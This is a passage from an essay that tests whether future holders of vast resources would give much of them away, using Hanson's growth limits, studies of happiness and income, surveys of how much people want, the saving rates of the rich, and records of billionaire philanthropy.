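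Greater abundance would close most of that gap. If the world were a million times richer, giving all ten billion people their $1 million would use 0.01% of the total, and the rest would go to the shared good. Someone confident that personal wants saturate therefore has less reason to care how many controllers there are, apart from concerns about what kind of person tends to win sole power. But anyone who suspects that those wants are unlimited has a strong reason to want power widely shared and a government able to tax.

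### Whose good gets the money

Coordination can make people generous without making them impartial. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 when spent on himself, 0.01 when spent on his nation, and 0.0001 when spent on something all humanity values. A billion of the world's ten billion people share his nationalism. If they all agree to fund the nation, each unit he contributes is matched by the others and brings the nation a billion units, which he values at 10 million. An agreement among all ten billion people to fund the universal good would bring it ten billion units for each one he contributes, but he values those at only 1 million, so he and his fellow nationalists choose to fund the nation.

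On these numbers, a bloc of just over 100 million people would be enough to tempt the nationalist away from the universal agreement. As sole ruler he would have spent everything on himself. Now he is very generous, but only towards his own people. The model doesn't support premise 5, because the money goes to whatever a large enough group feels strongly about. Even a good that all humanity agreed on might be parochial. For instance, people might fill space with happy humans when other kinds of mind could have got more joy from the same resources.

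A good that everyone values might also become harder to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in their Forethought essay that people now agree on health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, people who think pleasure is what matters and people who think getting what one wants is what matters would begin to design quite different lives. Each might find the other's ideal worthless. In the ten-billion-person example, people would buy none of the shared good if they valued it less than half as much, so partial disagreement could be enough to undo the result.

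Under a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Forethought also discusses, even a sole ruler would have a reason to fund widely valued goods. If the universe holds vast numbers of distant agents who reason as he does, his choice is evidence about theirs. He can therefore expect that if he chooses something they all value, many of them will choose it too. A ruler would act on this reasoning only if he accepted it and believed that those agents' choices were correlated with his own.

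### Whether abundance would last

Everything above assumes that controllers stay rich, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks that most beings eventually won't be. In *Limits to growth* (2009), he argues that the economy cannot keep growing at its present rate for even ten thousand years. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 10⁸⁶ in that time. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to yield a million times what the whole world produces today.

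Populations, by contrast, can keep doubling for as long as there is anything to live on. Even if settlers spread out at the speed of light, the volume of space they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and a steadily doubling population would eventually outgrow it. Hanson concludes that within a million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could grow.

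Population need not grow as fast as it could, and in rich countries people now have few children. Hanson expects natural selection to end these low birth rates. As *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009) summarises his argument, people will adapt genetically to the conditions that now keep families small, and the population will grow until most humans or their successors live at subsistence. He has called the present era of plenty a "dream time", and still used the phrase in an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025).

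Cultures compete as well as genes, so even if culture keeps changing faster than genes and stays ahead of each adaptation, a culture that teaches its members to have eight children will tend to outgrow one that doesn't. Econlib (2009) offers a reply that doesn't depend on what other families do. A family can have few children and put the money it saves into a trust that owns land and capital, which gain value as population rises. Its descendants stay rich even as they become a smaller share of humanity.

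Hanson could accept that, because his prediction is mainly about median income. He says so in his replies to *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Wei Dai's list of ways the prediction might fail. If one person owned half of everything and everyone else lived at subsistence, the median would still be at subsistence. The cheap altruism argument is about whoever controls resources, so it depends on whether rich owners would keep most of the resources.

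If they did, premise 1 could still hold, but kindness would cost far more. In the earlier example, an economy a million times larger paid everyone $1 million a year, with the population still at 8 billion. If the population had also grown a million times larger, the same payments would total 73 times the economy's output. The controllers could afford smaller gifts, but the recipients might use them to raise more children, who would also need gifts. And if growing populations had taken most of the resources from the rich owners, the controllers would themselves be poor and have nothing to spare.

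Two of the escapes on Dai's list matter most here. In the first, defence is so much easier than attack that every nation or family can limit its population and hold off everyone else. Hanson replied that this would protect income only in the places that chose restraint, so the global median would still fall. But those owners would stay rich and keep a share of the resources that no rival could take. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar judgement. Carlsmith worries that good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. The commenter guesses that letting such values compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value, but thinks serious precautions would be necessary if attackers had the advantage in space.

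The second escape is a world government that controls population everywhere. Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making body at the top a singleton. It could be a dictatorship or a democracy of billions. Bostrom writes in *What is a Singleton?* that it could deliberately change which traits selection favours, so that having the most descendants was no longer an advantage. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no rival remains to overtake it.

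So abundance could last even if Hanson's argument is right, but premise 1 depends on somebody keeping order, by defence or by law, for far longer than any government has lasted. A government strong enough to do this could probably also collect taxes to fund moral public goods, but a bad one could use the same powers to do great harm.

### Whether altruists gain or lose ground

Christiano's original case for optimism was that patient people, many of them altruists, would slowly come to own most things. Suppose investments return 5% a year, altruists spend 1% of their wealth each year, and everyone else spends 4%. Altruists who start with 1% of all wealth would then own half of it after about 160 years.

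Saving increases altruists' share of total wealth only while they hold on to their money, because giving it away reduces their wealth as much as spending it does. An altruist who spends 1% of his wealth on himself and gives away 3% keeps the same proportion as a neighbour who spends 4% on yachts. If altruists like him start with 1% of total wealth, their share stays at 1% indefinitely.

In *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?*, Mati_Roy (2020) lists further considerations on each side. Altruists may take more profitable risks, because there are always more people to help. Suppose a hundred founders are each offered $100 million for their companies, and refusing gives each a 1 in 50 chance of $10 billion and otherwise nothing. If they mainly want a comfortable life, they sell for a total of $10 billion. If they are altruists and refuse, they can expect a total of about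 $20 billion, although about 98 of them will probably end up with nothing. Altruists who share the same values can also give each other money without elaborate contracts, since each knows the other will spend it on the same cause. Egoists cannot do this, because each wants to benefit a different person.

But people who give to the poor or pay for public goods lose wealth, and therefore influence, relative to those who don't. They could put the money in a fund and give it later, but Mati_Roy suspects that many want the satisfaction of giving now or want others to see them give. Some altruists would also have more children because they think extra happy people make the world better, while others would have fewer because they had given away the money or thought it wrong to create new people. Mati_Roy doesn't know which way the overall effect goes.

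Saving and risk-taking benefit anyone with open-ended, long-term wants, including fanatics and egoists, so these behaviors do little to separate kind controllers from the rest.

While growth lasts, controllers who give early fall behind those who don't. If Hanson is right about the limits to growth, that disadvantage will eventually shrink. Once owners have claimed everything within reach and returns have fallen close to zero, an altruist can give on a vast scale without losing much future growth. To get that far, he and his successors would have to turn down nearly every request for help for thousands of years and still want to help at the end.

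## Whether personal wants run out: surveys and spending data

Controllers will have much to spare for others only if their wants for themselves level off, as premise 2 assumes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and he expected growth to satisfy these within about a century. Relative needs are for things that make people feel superior to others, and Keynes thought these "may indeed be insatiable", because when everyone gets richer it takes more to stand out.

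Keynes expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between four and eight times by 2030, after which three hours of work a day would be plenty. Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown roughly as he expected, but most people with full-time jobs still work more than twice those hours. Perhaps inventors keep adding to absolute needs, or perhaps relative needs account for more of people's work than he assumed. Keynes also anticipated the cheap altruism argument, remarking that it would still be reasonable to seek wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to seek it for oneself. But he was not encouraged by the rich of his own day, most of whom he thought had failed badly at finding something worthwhile to do with their freedom.

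### Happiness and income

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton published apparent evidence that wants run out quite early as income rises. They used more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

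Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Across 1.7 million reports, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. This may be because money does little for bereavement or depression. Above $100,000, happiness kept rising at much the same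 rate among people of middling happiness, and rose faster than before among the happiest. These increases didn't show up in the Gallup data because most people on high incomes already gave the happiest possible answers.

Happiness shows no general plateau at the incomes these studies cover, but it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so the returns to each extra dollar diminish steeply. In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?*, Killingsworth explains that a 10% rise in income goes with the same rise in happiness at any income, so an extra dollar goes with a hundredth as much additional happiness at $2 million as at $20,000. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale. If the same line continued, the next five points would take an income of about $4 million a year, and the five after that about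 $70 million.

These effects are small even at ordinary incomes. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was only 0.09. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. Both studies compared people with different incomes, so they can't show that a raise would make any particular person happier.

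The cheap altruism argument works even if personal wants never level off, because in the earlier model a controller with logarithmic personal wants and a weak linear wish to help others gives away nearly everything once he is rich enough. In *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, Quiggin (2023) calls the logarithm the classic answer to how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one, an answer that goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated a slightly faster decline in *The marginal utility of income* (2008), using surveys of life satisfaction and happiness from more than 50 countries. They found that the value of the next dollar falls by about 58% each time income doubles, compared with 50% for the logarithm. The British Treasury has used nearly the same rate in its guidance on public spending. At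 that rate, the man who stopped spending on himself at $10 million in the earlier table would stop at about $3.4 million. That is encouraging for premise 2, but the estimate comes from people who mostly earn far less than that.

### Happiness among the very rich

Few surveys reach anyone with a large fortune. Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985), in *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, contacted 100 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, and 49 of them, each worth more than $125 million, took part. They were only modestly happier than 62 people picked from telephone directories in the same areas. None of the respondents believed money was a major source of happiness.

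*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used much larger samples, from two surveys of just over 2,000 millionaires each, across 17 countries. In the first, average life satisfaction was 5.79 out of 7 for people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million and 5.84 for those with more than $15 million. In the second, average happiness was 7.81 out of 10 for people with less than $2 million and 8.03 for those with more than $10 million.

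Killingsworth has since argued that great wealth is associated with much more happiness than this suggests. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports his finding that millionaires and billionaires are significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. He compared his phone sample with two groups from earlier studies, millionaires around the world and people from the Forbes list, which match the samples just described. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

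A gap that size is compatible with diminishing returns, because going from a middle income to a great fortune multiplies a person's resources far more than going from a low income to a middle one. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that satisfaction barely rose with wealth among Donnelly's millionaires. If satisfaction kept climbing at the same rate, someone with $15 million should be clearly more satisfied than someone with $2 million. Satisfaction may level off around the first few million. Or the wealthy samples may differ from the phone sample in ways unrelated to money, since fewer than a quarter of the millionaires in the first survey lived in the United States.

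Lottery winners are useful here because chance decides who gets the money. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which 22 people who had won an average of about $480,000 were no happier than their neighbours. In another, 137 people who had won an average of about $200,000 had more mental stress in the year they won and slightly better wellbeing two years later. Both samples are small, and a few hundred thousand dollars is far from abundance.

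Happiness is also an indirect measure of whether personal wants run out. A controller will spend his resources on whatever he wants, and people can keep wanting things that no longer make them happier.

### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. To keep them from thinking about the work or risk of getting rich, the study had them choose among imaginary lotteries with equal odds. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. Anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the top prize, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

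Between 8% and 39% of people did so, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) reports that most people in India and Russia chose $1 million or less. The United States was an exception, where most people wanted at least €95 million (roughly $100 million), according to *So you want to be very rich?* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

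Most people say their wants are limited, and the limits are tiny compared with what a controller would own. But controllers won't be a random sample. The people who chose the top prize tended to value power, success and independence, and people like that are more likely to seek control over vast resources. A country's level of development made no difference to how common limited wants were, which counts against the idea that abundance by itself makes people content.

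Taken at face value, the contented majority's answers support premise 2 but count against premise 4, because they suggest that many people's altruistic wants run out at about the same point as their selfish ones. Someone who picked $10 million turned down another $99.99 billion that he could have given away, even though the larger prize required no more work or risk and the odds of winning it were the same. If he had an open-ended wish to help others, he should have chosen the top prize. The people who did choose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did. However, the phrase "ideal life" may have led people to think only of their own households, or they may have wanted to avoid the trouble that comes with a huge fortune.

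Some economists replied that older evidence already showed wants to be insatiable. American surveys from 1975 to 1991 had asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Richard Easterlin concluded from these surveys that as people's incomes rise, they go on wanting about two more goods than they have. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analysed the full set of 11,865 people, whereas Easterlin had used selected parts of it. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, reports that people on higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, that many had none, and that only about half wanted a lot of money.

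Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything people might want. Bain considers this a double standard, since nobody had raised the same objection against Easterlin. The objection is still good, because somebody who owns all ten goods may want an eleventh. The surveys also found that the share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, while the country was getting richer, which is less favourable to the idea that wants run out.

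Donnelly and colleagues surveyed people who were already rich. In their second survey, they asked how much more wealth people would need to move up one point on a ten-point happiness scale. Of the 1,760 who answered, 37% said that no increase would change their happiness, which could mean either that they had enough or that no realistic sum would help. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. They then asked 887 people who thought more money would help, and who were not yet near the top of the scale, how much wealth they would need to become "extremely happy". About three quarters said they would need at least double what they had, and many said ten times as much.

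People worth $1 million and people worth more than $10 million gave similar answers. This is to be expected if wants are logarithmic, because each further step then requires the same multiple of what a person already has. The answers also show that people can overestimate how much happier more wealth would make them. Nearly half expected to gain a point of happiness by doubling their wealth or less, but people in the same survey who were at least five times as rich were only about a fifth of a point happier. A controller who made the same mistake about galaxies would want more of them even if they did little for him.

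### What the rich do with money they don't spend

How people use their money is better evidence than what they say about imaginary prizes. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes looked at how American households' wealth changed during the 1980s in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004). Among households headed by people in their forties, the median saving rate was 1% of income in the poorest fifth, 24% in the richest fifth and 51% in the top 1%. Some of the high-income households were probably having an unusually good year, but saving rates also rose with several stand-ins for lifetime income, such as education and past earnings.

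Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, reached the same answer with newer data. For households nearing retirement, they divided total wealth, including pensions and Social Security, by lifetime earnings. The ratio was about 0.25 across the bottom 60% of earners and 1.01 for the top 2%. A study of Norwegian records had concluded that rich families pull ahead only because their assets rise in price. When Llanes and colleagues excluded those gains, the ratio for the top 2% fell to 0.71, still more than three times the ratio in the bottom 60%.

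So personal spending grows more slowly than income, at least across today's range of incomes. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, asked what the rest of the money is for. The richest 1% of Americans don't run down their wealth towards the end of their lives, as they would if they were saving for their own old age. They also put little into annuities, which turn savings into an income for life. In Carroll's model, even unusually patient people who also saved against emergencies built up far less wealth than the richest households have. Making such people safer would therefore probably not stop them accumulating wealth.

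Saving for children doesn't explain it either. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their main reason to save, and almost none of the wealthy elderly without children said they usually spent more than their income. Dynan and her co-authors also found that households with children saved no more than those without.

Carroll's explanation is that the rich value wealth for itself, or for something that comes with holding it, such as power. In his model, the value of another dollar of spending falls faster than the value of another dollar of wealth. In his example, a person with 1 unit of lifetime resources saves nothing, one with 10 units saves 71%, and one with 10,000 units saves 99%. The formula has the same shape as the earlier one, in which the share of his fortune that a controller gives away climbs towards 100%, but here the rising share is what he saves. *Wealth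 in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (Luo, Nie and Zou, 2021) notes that models of this type have since become more common in macroeconomics.

Nobody has to be especially greedy for this to happen. Most of the luxuries people associate with the rich, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets, so buying them uses up little wealth. Carroll calculates that when Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion and could expect a 10% return, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last to keep his fortune from growing. Once another dollar of ordinary spending is worth almost nothing to someone, even a slight liking for owning things is enough to make them put the rest of their money into assets.

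The growth of the largest fortunes fits this picture. In a memo supporting a wealth tax, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate that the average wealth of roughly the 400 richest Americans grew 6.5% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025, or about fifteenfold in total. The group's members change over time, so this figure doesn't track any one fortune. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the group donated only 0.6% of its wealth a year in 2018–20.

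Saving rates don't show why people save. Someone who loves owning things, someone who enjoys power and someone who plans to endow a foundation will all accumulate wealth, but only the last will do what the cheap altruism argument predicts. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie promised himself that he would retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, then kept going after he reached it. He also gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his fortune in shipping and railways, warned that anyone who gave away the surplus would give away the control. A controller who shared Vanderbilt's view would have a reason to refuse even gifts he could easily afford.

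### Wanting more than others have

Some rich people accumulate wealth because of what Keynes called relative needs. Carroll quotes the oil billionaire H. L. Hunt, who thought that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was, and described money as "just a way of keeping score".

Many people with ordinary incomes also care about rank. In *Is more always better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the first option, giving up half their real income to be ahead. Respondents cared most about rank in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about rank in holiday time.

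The choice was hypothetical and the sample came from one institution, but the result suggests that happiness data may mislead, because surveys that compare richer and poorer people in one country can't separate the pleasure of having more from the pleasure of having more than others. If much of the effect comes from rank, the value of extra material comfort may fall even faster than the logarithm implies, while the desire for rank persists however rich everyone becomes.

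How much that would take from other people depends on what rivals a controller has. A sole ruler is already first and would need to spend little to stay there. Solnick and Hemenway asked about a single choice at an ordinary income, so their results can't show how much rivals of similar wealth would spend to outdo each other. The amount also depends on what controllers compete over, because a contest to own the most galaxies would use all available resources, while a contest over praise need not use many.

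### Wants for things no one can yet buy

Everyone in these studies expected to live an ordinary human life and could buy only things that already exist. Ten million dollars pays for several decades of great comfort. Even the top lottery prize, $100 billion, could not have bought another ten thousand years of life, a second copy of the winner or a planet. Some of the people who were content with $10 million might want far more if it could buy those things. But some who chose the $100 billion may only have liked the idea of being the richest person alive.

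A wish for a very long life is probably the most common of these wants, but length alone would use few resources. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 10,000 watts, counting industry and transport. The energy the Sun gives off in one second, if it could all be stored, would support one person at that rate for about a quadrillion years. A controller who only wanted to go on living as rich people do now would leave almost all of a galaxy unused. He would need much more only if he also wanted each year to contain more than the last, or wanted a great many copies of himself to live that life. A wish for territory has no comparable limit, because someone who wants to own space for its own sake can always want another star.

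Keynes's "purposive" man might find such things hard to resist. He cares more about the distant results of his actions than about enjoying anything now. He loves his cat's kittens instead of his cat, then only the kittens' kittens, and so on "to the end of cat-dom". Keynes thought such people were seeking a false immortality, and hoped that abundance would at least stop everyone else from admiring them. Real immortality might cure a controller of this habit, or it might let him continue it forever. In that case he could own a galaxy for a million years, always saving it for some later purpose, without enjoying it or giving any of it away.

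## How much of their wealth the rich give away

The investor Warren Buffett died on 1 December 2026. Lars Hanson (2026) reports in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* that Buffett had given away at least $66 billion since 2006 and still had about $157.5 billion, nearly all of which should go to charitable foundations by the end of 2034. He gave away 30% of his fortune, or more than 99% if promises count.

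### Ways of counting

Forbes, which ranks the 400 richest Americans each year, measures a person's lifetime gifts as a share of those gifts plus their current wealth. For Buffett, this is $66 billion out of $223.5 billion, or 30%.

The method values each gift at what it was worth when the donor made it, which understates the generosity of people who give early if the assets later rise in value. Buffett would have looked more generous if he had given the same shares later, because they kept rising for years after he gave them away. In 2026 Forbes introduced another measure, True Net Worth, which counts past gifts at the value they have since grown to. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* reports that by this measure Buffett had given away 59% of his wealth ($214 billion, with $149 billion kept) and Bill Gates had given away 77% ($356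 billion, with $108 billion kept).

Other analysts compare one year's gifts with the donor's wealth. Fox Business's *How much do billionaires donate to charity?* reports that the 20 richest Americans gave $8.7 billion in 2018, or 0.8% of what they owned. That is far below a lifetime figure of 30%, but a small annual share can lead to a much larger lifetime share. Suppose a woman's fortune earns 7% a year and she gives away 2% of it each year, so it grows by 5%. Her lifetime share, by Forbes's original method, will slowly approach two sevenths, or 29%. For any steady donor whose fortune is still growing, the lifetime share approaches the share of her investment returns that she gives away, and such returns are the closest thing most billionaires have to an income.

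A gift to a foundation may take decades to reach anyone. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the median payout in 2024 was 5.1% among the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion, while foundations' investments returned an estimated 12%. At those rates, a foundation's assets grow even as it makes grants. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors can recommend grants whenever they like, have no minimum payout. By 2025, four of the largest organisations running such funds held $6.84 for every $1 they paid out. Donors to either kind of institution can no longer spend the money on themselves, but they keep a say in where it goes. If Carroll is right that rich people value the power that comes with wealth, a foundation lets them keep some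 of that power.

Pledges and wills are the least certain forms of giving, because the donor can change both. In July 2026 Buffett left the Gates Foundation out of his yearly gifts after giving it more than $47 billion over two decades. He still promised to give away nearly everything, but he changed the recipients.

### The Forbes record

Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* reprints Forbes's results for 2025. The 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes and still had $6.6 trillion. Their giving was 4.6% of the combined total, down from 5% a year earlier. Forty per cent of the 400 had given less than 1%, and 74% had given less than 5%. Only eleven had given 20% or more. Forbes did not count money still held by foundations, and it found no information about giving by 31 people on the list.

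By September 2026 the group's wealth had reached $8 trillion, up $1.4 trillion in a year, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026). To keep the share they had given away over their lifetimes at 4.6%, they would have had to give about $68 billion that year. The year before, their recorded lifetime giving rose by $32 billion.

A few donors account for most of the giving. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that the 25 largest American givers had donated $275 billion by early 2026. This was 14% of their combined fortunes, the lowest share since 2021, according to the newsletter Build With Bracket. If one takes those 25 out of the Forbes 400, the remaining members have given away roughly 1%. (The two lists are a few months apart and may not overlap completely, so this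 is only approximate.)

The share of their wealth that rich people give away varies enormously. The financier George Soros has given away more than 75% of his fortune. MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from the company's founder Jeff Bezos, had given away 36% by September 2025 and 46% a few months later. By then Buffett had given away 32%, Bezos 2% and Elon Musk 0.06%. Soros and Musk could both afford any ordinary comfort many thousands of times over, so abundance can't explain why Soros's share was over a thousand times as large as Musk's.

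The very richest don't give the largest shares either. Of the 12 richest Americans, only Buffett had given away more than a tenth of his wealth. Fortune (2026) notes that just 19 of the 50 largest donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest. This is partly because people who give a lot move down the rich list. If Gates had kept everything, he would have about $464 billion and be second only to Musk. Anyone who gave away enough to fall below $3.8 billion dropped off the 2025 list, so the 4.6% somewhat understates the generosity of people who were once that rich.

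That bias matters less if one looks only at new wealth. In the earlier model, a person whose own wants are satisfied gives away every further dollar. Between the 2024 and 2025 lists, the 400 became $1.2 trillion richer and their recorded gifts rose by $32 billion, so they gave less than $3 for each $100 they gained. Donors may need a few years to catch up when share prices jump. But the proportion of members who had given under 5% was the highest since Forbes began scoring them in 2020, so they do not seem to be catching up.

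### Musk and his companies

Musk has come nearer to a controller's wealth than anyone else. Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation*, reports that the foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025. More than $310 million of it went to another nonprofit that Musk founded to run a school in Texas, and $20 million went to a donor-advised fund that he advises. That left less than $70 million for everyone else. The foundation's assets grew by more than $1 billion that year. True Net Worth puts Musk's gifts at $19 billion, or about 2% of his fortune, perhaps because it counts shares he has given to the foundation and the original measure does not.

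Musk says his companies do the good that other people expect from charity. Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation from The Economist, reports that he sees Tesla's electric cars, SpaceX's exploration of space and political debate on X as his great contributions to humanity. He has agreed with another businessman that many charities make the world worse.

Musk's ownership of his companies shows little about what he would do if helping people conflicted with getting richer. Tesla's customers paid for their cars, and the business made him richer, as selling bread does for Adam Smith's baker. His companies would be evidence of generosity in the sense used here if he had accepted a much smaller fortune to help more people. A company can still do people far more good than its owner earns from it, and someone who thought his company did more good per dollar than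 any charity would have a reason to keep his money there.

### Giving as a share of income

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the cheap altruism argument partly because of a rough estimate of how much billionaires give. They estimated that the world's billionaires hold $16 trillion, earn $800 billion a year (a 5% return) and give away $50 billion a year, or about 6% of their income.

According to Scripps News, there were more than 3,400 billionaires by 2026, worth over $20 trillion in total. A 5% return on that is about $1 trillion. If they still give $50 billion a year, the share of their return that they give away has fallen to 5%. If they all give at the rate of the American 400, whose $32 billion in gifts was about 0.5% of their wealth, they give nearly $100 billion, or about 10% of their return.

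| Estimate | Yearly giving | Yearly income or gain | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | $50 billion | $800 billion | 6% |
| 2026 wealth, same giving | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 5% |
| 2026 wealth, giving at the American 400's rate | $97 billion | $1 trillion | 10% |
| American 400, actual gain to September 2025 | $32 billion | $1.2 trillion | 3% |

The last row is lower because the 400 gained far more than 5% that year. None of these versions comes near the share the strong conclusion requires.

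Collins and colleagues calculate that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy person gives to charity, because gifts reduce several taxes at once. Most of the ultra-wealthy still give little, and a controller with no government above him would get no such subsidy.

Ordinary Americans provide a comparison. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports total giving in the United States of $617 billion that year. This is about 2% of GDP, compared with just over 2% in 2016, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Hold the Toasts to Generosity*. The share has stayed close to 2% since the 1970s, as the fixed-share model predicts, although output per person has more than doubled after inflation.

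Billionaires, then, probably give a few times as much of their income as the country as a whole, but they may give no more of their wealth. American households owned about $92 trillion in 2016, so total giving was roughly 0.4% of their wealth. Inside Philanthropy also calculated that the richest 1% of households, who owned at least $30 trillion, gave about $130 billion, which is the same share. The national total includes gifts from companies and foundations, so households outside the top 1% gave a slightly smaller share of their wealth than these figures suggest.

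The average billionaire has about $6 billion, some thirty thousand times as much as a typical American household. Between those two levels of wealth, the share of income given away roughly triples, from 2% to 6%. If it tripled again with every further thirty-thousandfold increase, someone a million times richer than today's billionaires would give about a quarter of their income. Nobody has data near that level, and there is no particular reason to expect the trend to continue so smoothly. But anyone who expects controllers to give away nearly everything must assume that behaviour changes sharply at some level of wealth that no one has yet reached.

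### Giving late in life

Defenders of the rich say that the Forbes figures are measured partway through people's lives, before they have finished giving. Buffett is the best example, because a count of his lifetime gifts would leave out 70% of what he planned to give.

If many rich people followed his example, charities would receive enormous bequests. Suppose members holding 1% of the Forbes 400's $6.6 trillion died in 2025, a low rate for a group with an average age of about 70. If they had left everything to charity, their estates would have provided $66 billion, more than the $62 billion that all Americans together left to charity that year. Fore (2026) reports in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard,' Americans gave a record sum* that the $62 billion was 17% more than the year before. About $3.1 billion of it came from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, seven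 years after his death.

More could go to charity later, because fortunes often pass to a widow or widower first, and the largest ones now belong to people who may live for decades. Even so, if the very rich commonly left everything to charity, charitable bequests would be larger than they are.

Late giving also counts against the cheap altruism argument because some of it depends on the giver's approaching death. Buffett hurried because he was dying. *Before he died at 96, Warren Buffett was giving away billions faster than ever* (Lake, 2026) describes two years of his warnings that "Father Time always wins", followed by a rush of gifts in his final months. When he set the 2034 target, he explained that his children were growing older too. A dying man gives up nothing by leaving his money to strangers, except what his heirs might have had. Controllers who had stopped ageing would never reach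 that point. They could go on intending to give for as long as they liked, without the deadline that prompts some of today's giving.

### Shares that are hard to sell, and money that is hard to give well

Tronco qualifies the figure for Musk's giving by noting that most of Musk's wealth is in SpaceX and Tesla shares. A founder who sold a large part of his company at once might push down its share price and alarm other investors.

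However, donors don't have to sell their shares, because they can give them away directly. Buffett gave his $66 billion as Berkshire Hathaway stock, and Scott has funded her giving with Amazon stock. Musk gave his own foundation $64 million of Tesla shares. But a founder who gives away shares loses votes, and with them control of the company. Vanderbilt kept his surplus for that reason. It is also a reason to expect controllers, who by definition have control, to keep theirs.

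Musk's other defence is that "it is very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness". People who do it professionally partly agree. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, says that putting charitable money to use is hard and doesn't happen automatically (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Charities that suddenly receive ten times their budget may waste much of the money. Some donors try to avoid this by spending slowly and doing a lot of research. Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz work this way through the funder Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014.

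Yet Moskovitz is one of the eleven people on the 2025 Forbes list who had given away at least 20%, so a careful donor can still give away a substantial share. Scott, by contrast, generally lets recipients decide how to use the money. Lake (2026) reports in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* that her organisation made more than 2,700 gifts worth $26 billion in about five years. The $7.2 billion it gave in 2025 was more than a third of that year's $19.2 billion in American "megagifts".

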